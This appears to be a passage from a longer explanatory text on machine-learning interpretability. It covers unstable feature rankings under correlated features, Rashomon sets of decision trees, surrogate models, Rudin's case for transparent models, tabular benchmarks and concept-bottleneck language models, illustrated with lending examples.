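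Caraker and colleagues use a symmetry argument to explain why feature rankings can change when a model is retrained. If two features are interchangeable in the data, swapping them does not change the relationship between features and outcome. Swapping their roles in any model therefore gives another model with the same expected error, but with the two features' relevance scores exchanged. If the training procedure also treats the features alike, each order is equally likely, so any fixed order disagrees with half of the trained models.

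This argument applies to independent features too. Correlation matters because it makes unequal models cheap. Let the outcome be x₁ + x₂ plus noise, where both features have variance 1 and correlation ρ. A model that predicts (1 + δ)x₁ + (1 − δ)x₂ gives too much weight to x₁, and its extra squared error is

δ² × Var(x₁ − x₂) = 2δ²(1 − ρ).

For δ = 0.2, the extra error is 0.08 if the features are independent, but only 0.008 if their correlation is 0.9. Small sampling variations can easily outweigh an error of 0.008, so training may produce a model that relies more on either feature.

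### How strongly boosting favours one feature

Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost, can reinforce a chance preference for one of two correlated features, x₁ and x₂. It trains trees one after another, each on the errors left by the previous ones. If the first tree happens to use x₁, it removes much of the signal that x₁ shares with x₂, so splitting on x₂ reduces the error less in later trees. Caraker and colleagues estimate that the favoured feature will appear in 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, that is about 5.3 times as many.

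They tested the formula on simulated data with groups of five correlated features. The table shows the ratio for trees of different depths.

| Correlation | Formula | One split per tree | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 2.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1.99 | 1.30 | 1.90 | 2.49 |
| 0.95 | 10.26 | 2.16 | 1.32 | 2.03 | 2.62 |

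At a correlation of 0.9, the measured ratio was 1.99 for trees with one split and 1.30 for trees of depth 3, far below the prediction. The formula assumes that the first tree captures all of the variance in x₁, but a single split of a normally distributed feature captures only 2/π of it, or about 64%. Allowing for this lowers the prediction to 1/(1 − 0.64 × 0.81), or about 2.1, which is close to the 1.99 measured for one-split trees.

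Even with the correction, the formula is inaccurate for deeper trees. At depth 3, the ratio hardly depends on the correlation, probably because each tree can split on several members of the group. At depth 10, the ratio is already above 2 at a correlation of 0.3. The theorem does not depend on this formula, and even a small imbalance is enough to determine a ranking.

### How often rankings flip

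Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on a standard breast cancer dataset with 569 cases and 30 features, changing only the random seed, which also determined the split into training and test data. They ranked the features by mean absolute Shapley score. Two features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", describe the largest cell nuclei in a sample and have a correlation of 0.98. Their order flipped in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

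Part of the instability comes from the changing test data. When the training and test sets stayed fixed and only the randomness of training varied, the number of the 435 pairs with a flip rate above 10% fell from 162 to 102. The least stable pairs still flipped about half the time.

High correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In the same dataset, "mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time because one is clearly more important than the other.

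To find out how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. In 71 datasets, at least one pair of features had a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the 77 (68%), at least one such pair had a flip rate above 10%, which means at least three of the 20 models ranked the two features in the less common order. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

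The 68% figure counts every dataset with at least one unstable pair, even if both features are near the bottom of the ranking, and datasets with many features have far more pairs that could qualify. Caraker and colleagues call the figure a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But it could also be too high. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% would flip in at least three of 20 models about 8% of the time, so a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs could easily qualify by chance. The survey supports the conclusion that unstable pairs are common, but provides little evidence about how often the most important features change places.

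In lending, how often correlated features flip in rank depends heavily on the data. Caraker and colleagues open with a hypothetical credit model in which income and the ratio of debt to income each rank first in about half of the retrained models. A lender that has to give reasons for a refusal would then cite "insufficient income" or "excessive debt" depending on the random seed. In their simulated credit data, the two features had a correlation of 0.99 but flipped only 8% of the time. In a real dataset of 32,581 loans, none of the three correlated pairs flipped.

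Reasons given to individuals may be less stable than global rankings. In another simulation, the model used five correlated kinds of income, including salary, bonus and overtime. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason given depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

### Who needs a stable ranking

The theorem is a problem only for someone who needs all three properties. A person explaining one deployed model can give up stability. If that model relies on income and a retrained version relies on the debt ratio, a faithful ranking should change, and an applicant refused by the first model needs an explanation of that model.

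If an audit finds that a deployed model uses a feature, that finding stays true even if another seed would have produced a different model. Caraker and colleagues therefore go too far when they call an audit based on a single model a coin flip. In their example, an auditor checks whether a lender's model relies on postcode, a possible proxy for ethnicity, when postcode and income are correlated and about equally useful. Retraining might reverse the order of the two features, but the auditor's finding is about the model that makes decisions about people. Their objection is serious if the auditor draws conclusions about the lender's training procedure or about models not yet trained.

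Someone who uses a ranking to learn about the world does need it to be stable. A medical researcher who reports that nucleus perimeter predicts cancer better than nucleus area is making a claim about tumours. If the order changes with the random seed, the model provides no evidence for that claim. Caraker and colleagues say that published studies have treated the order of several such pairs in the breast cancer data as stable. But a stable ranking is not enough to support a claim about causes. The subscription renewal model discussed earlier could rank bug reports highly after every retraining, even though bugs do not cause renewals.

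Changing the method doesn't remove the problem. In one comparison on the breast cancer data, 91% of pairs were unstable under permutation scores and 41% under Shapley scores. Conditional scores also cannot separate two features with equal effects and symmetrical roles. Fixing the random seed, or turning off random sampling in XGBoost, makes the result reproducible, but only for that exact dataset. When Caraker and colleagues did this and trained on different 80% samples of the cases, 45 pairs were still unstable.

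### Averaging over many models

Researchers can also give up completeness and allow ties. Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains many models with different seeds, computes each feature's mean absolute Shapley score in each model, and averages these scores over the models. If two features are interchangeable, their averages approach the same value as the number of models grows.

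The averages will almost never be exactly equal, so the analyst needs a rule for declaring a tie. For M models, Caraker and colleagues calculate

Z = |mean difference between the two scores| ÷ (standard deviation of the differences / √M),

and treat the features as tied if Z is below 1.96. In a simulation with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9, averaging over 25 models lowered the flip rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. Repeatedly resampling the data used to explain one model made no difference, since the instability comes from differences between models.

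When two features are nearly equal in importance, ranking them consistently may require averaging over far more models. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area", the flip rate was still 45% with averages over 10 models and 30% with 25. It reached zero with 50, but presumably only because there were 50 models in total, so every average used the same ones. A formula in the same work suggests that this pair needs about 120 models to reduce the flip rate to 5%.

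Averaging across models also makes each correlated feature look less important. Suppose half of the lender's models implement the routing rule with the original income column and half with an exact copy. In each model, the column in use has a mean absolute Shapley score of 0.25 and the other has 0. Each column therefore averages 0.125, the same as salary, although income as a whole scores 0.25 in every model. Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting a total for each correlated group, which would avoid this mistake. In a letter to a rejected applicant, they would name income and the debt ratio jointly as the main factors.

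A ranking averaged over retrained models shows which features such models tend to rely on. It may be wrong for the deployed model, which could use only one of two features that rank equally on average.

### Single trees and the set of good trees

A single decision tree has the same problem, even though it is transparent. When two features are nearly identical, the training algorithm usually picks the one that separates the training examples slightly better, and it may never use the other. A different sample could reverse the choice. The tree in the Rashomon quartet doesn't show that x₂ contributes to the outcome. Its structure shows how it predicts, but not which other trees would have predicted equally well.

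Algorithms can now list those other trees. They usually look for sparse trees and measure the quality of a tree T by

C(T) = share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves,

where λ is a penalty chosen by the user. The Rashomon set contains every tree up to a given depth whose C is at most 1 + ε times the lowest possible. Such sets can be enormous. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that ten features and a depth of four can be enough for more than 10¹² trees.

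An earlier algorithm, TreeFARMS, finds the complete set but does not produce the trees in order of quality, so a user who stops it early may miss the best ones. SORTeD produces them from best to worst. It first finds the best tree, then builds each further one by combining the next-best subtrees on either side of a split, so it can stop after any number of trees. Arslan and colleagues report that it is up to 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS.

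*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, an algorithm that is faster than earlier methods but isn't guaranteed to find every good tree. For every possible split, PRAXIS quickly tries to build a good tree below it and checks whether the result stays within the permitted value of C. If not, it discards the split and everything that could follow from it. This can eliminate a good tree when the quick attempt is poor, but Heile and colleagues found that PRAXIS regularly recovered almost the whole set. With their default settings, the running time per tree grows only polynomially with the number of features and the depth, whereas the earlier methods can take exponential time per tree.

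The routing rule gives an example of such a list. Suppose the lender has two income columns, and the second is the imperfect copy from earlier, with a wrong entry for a random 1% of applicants. Let λ be 0.01 and ε be 0.2. The four-leaf tree that uses the correct column makes no errors, so C = 0.04 and the limit is 1.2 × 0.04 = 0.048. The same tree with the other column misclassifies 0.5% of applicants, so C = 0.045, which is within the limit. Every other tree exceeds the limit, including the six-leaf tree, which has C = 0.06.

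The set therefore contains two trees that differ only in which income column they use. *Position* (2024) describes a summary of such a set called model class reliance, which is the range of a feature's importance across all the models in the set. The permutation score of each income column ranges from 0 to about 0.25, while salary scores about 0.25 in both trees. The lender can see from these ranges that good trees of this kind have to use salary, but that the choice between the income columns is nearly arbitrary.

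## From a ranking to a model that people can read

The lender in the last example could compare readable trees directly, but an analyst often has only an opaque model and a ranking of its features. To work towards a readable model, the analyst can delete features and retrain, plot the effect of each feature, test for interactions and train a small tree. Each step adds information that the ranking leaves out.

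### A three-question tree for glacial lakes

Kahn, Arjel and colleagues (2026), in *Which Site, and When*, went from a ranking to a tree in a study of natural hazards in the Himalaya. Among other questions, they examined which glacial lakes are liable to burst through the rubble or ice that holds them back. They compared 426 lakes that had burst with lakes that had no recorded burst, using five features: elevation, slope, the ruggedness of the surrounding terrain, mean temperature and annual precipitation. An ensemble of boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.76 in areas held out from training, which means it rated a lake that had burst above one with no recorded burst about three times in four.

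Ruggedness had the highest average Shapley score, followed by precipitation and elevation. Kahn and colleagues then trained a single tree on these three features, with at most three conditions per path. Its AUC was 0.77, slightly above that of the ensemble. The first condition separates out lakes in flat surroundings, which have rarely burst. Among the others, the tree flags those in wetter places. A hydrologist who disagrees with the tree can point to the condition that seems wrong, which nobody can do with a ranking. However, the tree and the ensemble could disagree about many individual lakes despite their similar AUCs.

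Kahn and colleagues also checked the ranking by removing the top three features and retraining the model on slope and temperature alone. The AUC fell by about 0.1 for the whole region and by almost 0.2 within Nepal. This test applies the earlier leave-out score to a group of features instead of one. Removing a group helps when features overlap, as the lender's two income columns do, because the model can't make up for losing one by using the other.

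In a similar model for landslides, deleting the top three features and retraining made almost no difference to performance. Kahn and colleagues therefore make no claim about what that model depends on, reasoning that a model was not really using features if it performs about as well without them. Their caution is sensible, but their reasoning is wrong, because retraining produces a new model that can use substitutes the old one did not. Like the leave-out score, deletion shows whether the remaining data can replace a feature, not whether the existing model uses it.

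The largest error in the study came from the choice of comparison lakes. When Kahn and colleagues first compared the burst lakes with lakes from all over High Mountain Asia, the AUC was 0.92. Recorded bursts cluster in wet mountain ranges, while many of the comparison lakes lie on the dry Tibetan plateau, so a model could score well by distinguishing wet regions from dry ones. The AUC dropped to 0.76 when they used only comparison lakes within 50 km of a burst. Neither a deletion test nor a small tree would necessarily have exposed this problem. A tree that splits on rainfall looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know how the lakes were chosen.

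### When the top features are not enough

The same shortcut fails on the routing rule. The mean absolute Shapley scores are 0.25 for income (I), 0.25 for the guarantor (G) and 0.125 for salary (S), so an analyst who keeps the top two features would drop salary. Any tree trained on I and G alone has an error of at least 25%, because without salary, half of its decisions are no better than chance. A tree that splits only on income does just as well. The four-leaf tree, which uses all three features, makes no errors.

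Deleting the top features, I and G, would not have warned the analyst. It leaves only salary and raises the error from 0 to 50%, which appears to confirm the ranking. A more useful test is to delete the features that the analyst intends to drop. Deleting salary alone raises the error to 25%, as much as deleting income alone. Kahn and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they checked the three-feature tree against the full ensemble. The choice of measure also matters, because the best model that uses only I and G has a respectable-sounding AUC of 0.875 even though it gets a quarter of the decisions wrong.

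Plotting each feature's effect also shows whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction. In a partial dependence plot for the routing rule, a high income raises the average approval rate from 25% to 75%, and so does a guarantor. If the lender recorded income in pounds, the plot would show the income threshold as a jump in the curve. The plot for salary is flat at 50%, so the analyst might still drop that feature by mistake. Drawing a separate line for each applicant shows that salary raises the prediction for some applicants and lowers it for others, and these effects cancel out in the average.

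An interaction test compares the effect of one feature at different values of another. The table shows how much the second feature in each pair raises the approval rate, averaged over the third feature.

| Rule | Pair | Effect when the first feature is absent | Effect when it is present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | S, then I | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Routing | S, then G | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Routing | I, then G | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
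| Voting | any pair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Salary is the lowest-ranked feature, but it takes part in both interactions. Under the routing rule, income matters only for applicants with a salary, and a guarantor matters only for those without one. An analyst who tested for interactions only among the top-ranked features to save time would test income and guarantor, find no interaction, and wrongly conclude that the features' effects add up.

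Testing only pairs of features can miss interactions among larger groups. In the voting rule, no pair interacts on average, but all three features interact together, so the rule is not a sum of separate effects. Testing larger groups soon takes much more computation, because 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

### Training a tree to imitate a model

A surrogate tree learns from the outputs of the opaque model, whereas the tree for glacial lakes learned from recorded bursts. The analyst collects a set of inputs, classifies them with the opaque model, and trains a tree on the results as if they were the correct classes. The inputs don't need known outcomes, so there are usually plenty of them. The idea dates back to at least the 1990s, when a program called TREPAN extracted decision trees from neural networks by querying them.

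Analysts judge a surrogate g by its fidelity to the model π, usually on cases that they held back from training:

fidelity = share of cases in which g(x) = π(x).

Accuracy compares g(x) with the true class, and it can differ a great deal from fidelity. Singh and Anand (2016) found this in *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data*, which studies models that order web search results. They trained a neural network on 5,000 searches, then trained tree-based models to reproduce its ordering. Because the outputs were orderings, they measured fidelity with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of results that both models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

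After training on 15,000 searches, a tree-based model with access to all the features reached a tau of 0.74. With only 24 features that a person can easily understand, such as whether a page contains the search terms, tau was 0.43, which means that the model and the neural network put about 71% of pairs of pages in the same order. Yet about 56% of the top ten results were relevant for each of them, so by that measure this model worked as well as the network. Someone who used it to find out why the network preferred one page to another, however, would often get an explanation for a preference that the network did not have.

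A surrogate with high average fidelity can also be useless for one group. Suppose that 90% of the lender's applicants have a salary and that the surrogate uses only whether income is above the threshold. It agrees with the routing rule for every salaried applicant but for only half of the others. Its fidelity is still 95%, even though it leaves out two of the rule's three features.

A surrogate with perfect fidelity can still use a different mechanism from the model it explains. The six-leaf tree gives the same decision as the lender's four-leaf tree for every possible applicant, but it tests income first. If fidelity is perfect only on real cases, the surrogate and the model may also give different decisions on other cases. In the earlier example where guarantors sign only for people without a salary, a second rule approved everyone with a guarantor and matched the routing rule for all existing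 applicants. A salaried applicant with a low income who relied on that rule as a surrogate might find a guarantor, and the lender would still refuse the application.

### Different imitations of Amazon's system

If a company does not let auditors query its model, they may have to train their own model to imitate it. The news organisation The Markup wanted to know how Amazon ranks products, so it collected product listings and trained a random forest to predict their order. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this audit with five imitation models: The Markup's forest, a forest with default settings and three versions of logistic regression. The five models had accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72.

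According to Shapley scores, the most important feature in The Markup's forest was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by reviews. The forest with default settings was equally accurate, at 0.69, but gave the features different importances. A company that disliked the result of an audit could therefore dispute it by choosing another model to imitate its system. All five models got about three in ten predictions wrong, so they could work very differently from Amazon's system and from each other.

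Rawal and colleagues propose fitting one additive formula to the recorded outputs. During training, their method hides random subsets of the features so that the formula gives a reasonable estimate from whatever features are known. A feature's score is how much its value changes the estimate. This method also ranked Amazon brands first, but it gave a high score to products sold by Amazon itself, which the imitation models had not shown.

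They present the method as an alternative to imitation models, but the additive formula is itself a model trained to predict Amazon's outputs. Fixing its form avoids the choice between imitations, but does not ensure that the form is correct. Applied to the routing rule, the method would give salary a score of zero for every applicant, because salary does not help to predict the decision when its effect can only be added to the effects of the other features. The scores also describe what predicts the system's behaviour, which may include features that the system never uses. For example, the system might reward fast delivery, and products sold by Amazon might be delivered faster. Being sold by Amazon could then help to predict the output even if the system does not use that feature.

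The choice of model matters less when features are independent and clearly differ in importance. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) generated 10,000 credit scores from a linear formula with four independent features and trained five kinds of model on them. For all five, Shapley scores ranked credit inquiries first and credit history second, matching the formula. For two of the models, the scores reversed the order of the remaining two features, whose true importances were 25 and 24.

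### Rudin's case for transparent models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argued that an explanation is wrong in some cases unless it matches the model exactly, and then it is equivalent to the model and nobody needs the opaque version. She also argued that transparent models are often just as accurate, so an opaque one may have no advantage.

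The first premise is true by definition for surrogates, and Li shows how a small error can grow. Suppose that a surrogate is wrong in some region of the feature space by δ on average, and that its loss on the original population differs from that of the model by at most ε₀. If a share λ of the population is replaced by cases from that region, the surrogate's loss exceeds the model's by at least

λδ − ε₀.

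The surrogate that uses only income has an original error of 0.05. It is always wrong for applicants without a salary whose income and guarantor answers differ, so δ = 1. If people from this group replace a fifth of the applicants, the error is at least 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 by the formula, and the actual error would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.24. A lender that started advertising to self-employed people could see such a change without altering its model.

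The premise applies less well to relevance scores, which do not predict the model's outputs. A mean partial effect of zero for salary correctly describes an average, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that salary doesn't matter.

Li states the second premise too generally, saying that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. The lending trees are a counterexample, since the four-leaf tree is simpler than the six-leaf tree and gives the same answer for every applicant. This barely weakens Rudin's conclusion, because a lender that had found the four-leaf tree could use it as the model.

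Exact explanations of single predictions are a more serious exception to Rudin's first two premises, which work well as arguments against surrogates for a whole model. For example, "Salary and high income guarantee approval" is an exact statement about the routing rule and much shorter than the rule. Minimal sufficient sets can be incomplete without being wrong anywhere. As before, they are hard to compute for large neural networks.

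Not everyone can choose the model, either. An auditor of Amazon or an applicant turned down by a bank has to deal with whatever system the company runs, so post-hoc methods would be useful even if Rudin were right about what developers should build.

A developer can also use an opaque model to train a readable one and then discard the opaque model. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) defines a learning procedure that takes data, labels and an opaque function and returns a readable function, which is meant to eventually replace the opaque one. Once the readable model makes the decisions, its fidelity to the old model no longer matters. People can judge it by its own accuracy and see from its structure how it decides.

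### How much accuracy readable models give up

Whether transparent models are as accurate as opaque ones depends on which opaque models they are compared with, and the best opaque models have improved. In June 2025, *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, still ranked tuned boosted trees above TabPFNv2. TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of mostly synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled examples, it classifies new cases in one pass, without further training. By May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026), the report on a later version, described tabular foundation models as the strongest predictors on small and medium-sized benchmarks.

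*TabAbax* (2026), a November report on another tabular foundation model, compares 41 methods on 98 classification datasets. It rates them with the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of doing better on a given dataset.

| Model | Elo rating | Average rank out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1,377 | 9.5 |
| TabPFN-3 | 1,233 | 15.6 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,158 | 19.3 |
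| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,113 | 21.6 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,090 | 22.7 |
| Random forest (tuned) | 940 | 29.8 |
| Linear model (tuned) | 918 | 30.7 |

TabPFN-3 leads the linear model, the only readable model in the table, by 315 points, which implies that it would do better on about 86% of datasets. The random forest leads the linear model by only 22 points. The linear model has a better harmonic mean rank than the random forest, 17.0 against 22.0. This average gives extra weight to a method's best results, so the linear model is close to the top on some datasets. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) compares 38 methods on a different benchmark of 38 classification datasets, where the average ranks are 8.1 for TabPFN-3, 28.0 for a tuned random forest and 31.5 for a tuned linear model.

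Ranks show which method is best but not by how much, and in lending the margins are small. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) tests 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The average AUC was 0.764 for TabPFN-3 and 0.750 for CatBoost, the best of the older methods. This means that for every 100 pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, TabPFN-3 correctly ordered 1.4 more pairs on average.

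A separate test varied the number of loans. With 750 loans, the AUC was 0.700 for TabPFN-3, 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression, so CatBoost was barely better than a readable model. Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate most accurately, with an average error of 0.08 percentage points. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.42 percentage points. Lenders can correct this bias afterwards, but a lender that used the raw predictions to set aside money for losses would set aside too little.

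TabPFN-3 does not always score highest, either. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports results on eight medical datasets. XGBoost scored higher than TabPFN-3 on two sets of intensive-care records (0.819 against 0.792, and 0.792 against 0.759). TabPFN-3 scored higher on datasets about diabetes and heart disease, by less than 0.02 each time.

The figures above do not cover small trees or additive models, the readable models on which Rudin's argument most depends. An additive model can be much more flexible than a linear one. For example, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) uses boosting to learn a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so a person can plot the full effect of each feature. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes EBMs as competitive with XGBoost and random forests on common datasets. This fits the small gap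 that Selbæk and Hammer found between opaque models (AUC 0.917) and a directly trained additive model (AUC 0.900).

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares readable methods, testing 16 combinations of method and task on 137 datasets with numerical outcomes and 79 with two classes. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were generally best at predicting numbers. For classification, no method was reliably best, and dataset properties such as size or class balance did not help predict which would be. So a developer who tries only one small tree and finds it inaccurate has not shown that the problem needs an opaque model. Billa and colleagues also found that methods that search for especially simple models took much longer to train.

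There is a theoretical reason to expect simple models to do well on tabular data with noisy outcomes, such as loan repayments. Many different models predict almost equally well on such data, and a large set of these models, called a Rashomon set, is more likely to contain a simple one. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, 2026) cites proofs that competitive simpler models exist for this kind of data. The argument helps less when outcomes are nearly certain and depend on many features in complicated ways.

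The accuracy premise holds up well against random forests and reasonably well against boosted trees, at least for noisy data such as credit records. It looks weaker when linear models are compared with the newest foundation models, and the figures above don't show how close an EBM or a small tree would come to them.

### A new kind of readable tree

Developers are also making readable models more flexible. Babbar and colleagues start from falling rule lists, sequences of if-then rules ordered from high risk to low. A doctor using one can identify the patients at highest risk after one or two rules. But a list has only one path, which limits what it can express.

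A falling tree may branch. Along every path from the root, the risk must fall from each leaf where a case could have ended to the next, ignoring the sibling of the final leaf. High-risk cases therefore still tend to get a prediction early. One of the trees in the study predicts which intensive-care patients will die, based on their worst measurements in the first 24 hours.

Babbar and colleagues search for trees of limited depth that minimise

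share of cases misclassified + μ × number of branching nodes.

A node counts as branching if both of its answers lead to further questions, and the user chooses the penalty μ. A high penalty produces something close to a list, while a low one allows an ordinary-looking tree. The algorithm returns all the near-optimal trees, so a doctor who dislikes one can pick another.

No single answer determines the lender's decision, so a list whose rules each test one feature cannot represent the routing rule. The best falling list of this kind has an error of 25%. The four-leaf tree satisfies the falling condition, has one branching node and makes no errors, so the search would select the tree over the list whenever μ is below 0.25. In experiments by Babbar and colleagues, falling trees matched or outperformed falling rule lists and other readable models, and often needed fewer questions to reach a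 decision about high-risk cases.

### Images, text and transparent language models

All of these models need inputs that mean something to a person. Guidotti and colleagues define an image as a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel. A tree could test whether the pixel in row 112 and column 87 is brighter than some threshold, and a person could follow the tree to a leaf, but they couldn't tell from that test what the picture shows. If the camera moved slightly, the same object would fall on different pixels. Text has a similar problem, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Rudin's argument is hardest to apply to images and text, because someone first has to create the readable features.

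Concept bottleneck models are designed to do this inside a neural network. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the original design, in which the network first estimates concepts that people have labelled and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. For a chest X-ray, one concept might be fluid around the lungs. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the class. If the second step is a weighted sum, a doctor can see exactly how each concept contributed to the diagnosis, but still can't see how the network detected the fluid.

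Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs apply this idea to a language model called Steerling-8B. To get concepts for ordinary text, they extracted labels from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a program to mark these concepts in over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data. A concept module sits between the main network and the layer that chooses the next token, so the score of each possible token is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts and from a part that the labels do not cover.

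These contributions resemble relevance scores such as Shapley scores, but they are terms in the model's own calculation rather than the output of a separate procedure. People can also raise or lower a concept's contribution to change the text the model generates, without retraining it.

The training method helps with another problem of relevance scores. To measure the importance of an input word, an analyst has to remove it, but most models weren't trained on text with missing words, so the score depends on how they react to unfamiliar input. Steerling-8B avoids this because it is trained to fill in hidden tokens, which makes a missing word a normal input.

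Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the module lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow, and that larger models predict the concepts more accurately and rely on them more. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Its lower scores could come from the concepts or from less training, so the experiments with and without the module are better evidence that the concepts reduce performance only slightly.

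Steerling-8B is only partly transparent by the three levels introduced earlier. A person can check the final sum but cannot keep 33,000 concepts in mind, and nobody can read the billions of parameters in the network that calculates the concepts. The exact explanation covers only the last step of the computation, so explaining why the model detected a concept still requires post-hoc methods.

In Li's system, RashomonLLM, one language model writes explanations in ordinary sentences, a second uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions when the explanations and predictions are inconsistent. Li reports that the system predicts which customers will leave, how long patients will survive and what users will click on more accurately than existing methods, and concludes that explanation and prediction can support each other. Sentences can express conditions that a ranking cannot,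 such as "income matters only for applicants with a salary". But a language model still has to apply them, and a reader cannot follow how it does this the way they can follow a path through a decision tree.
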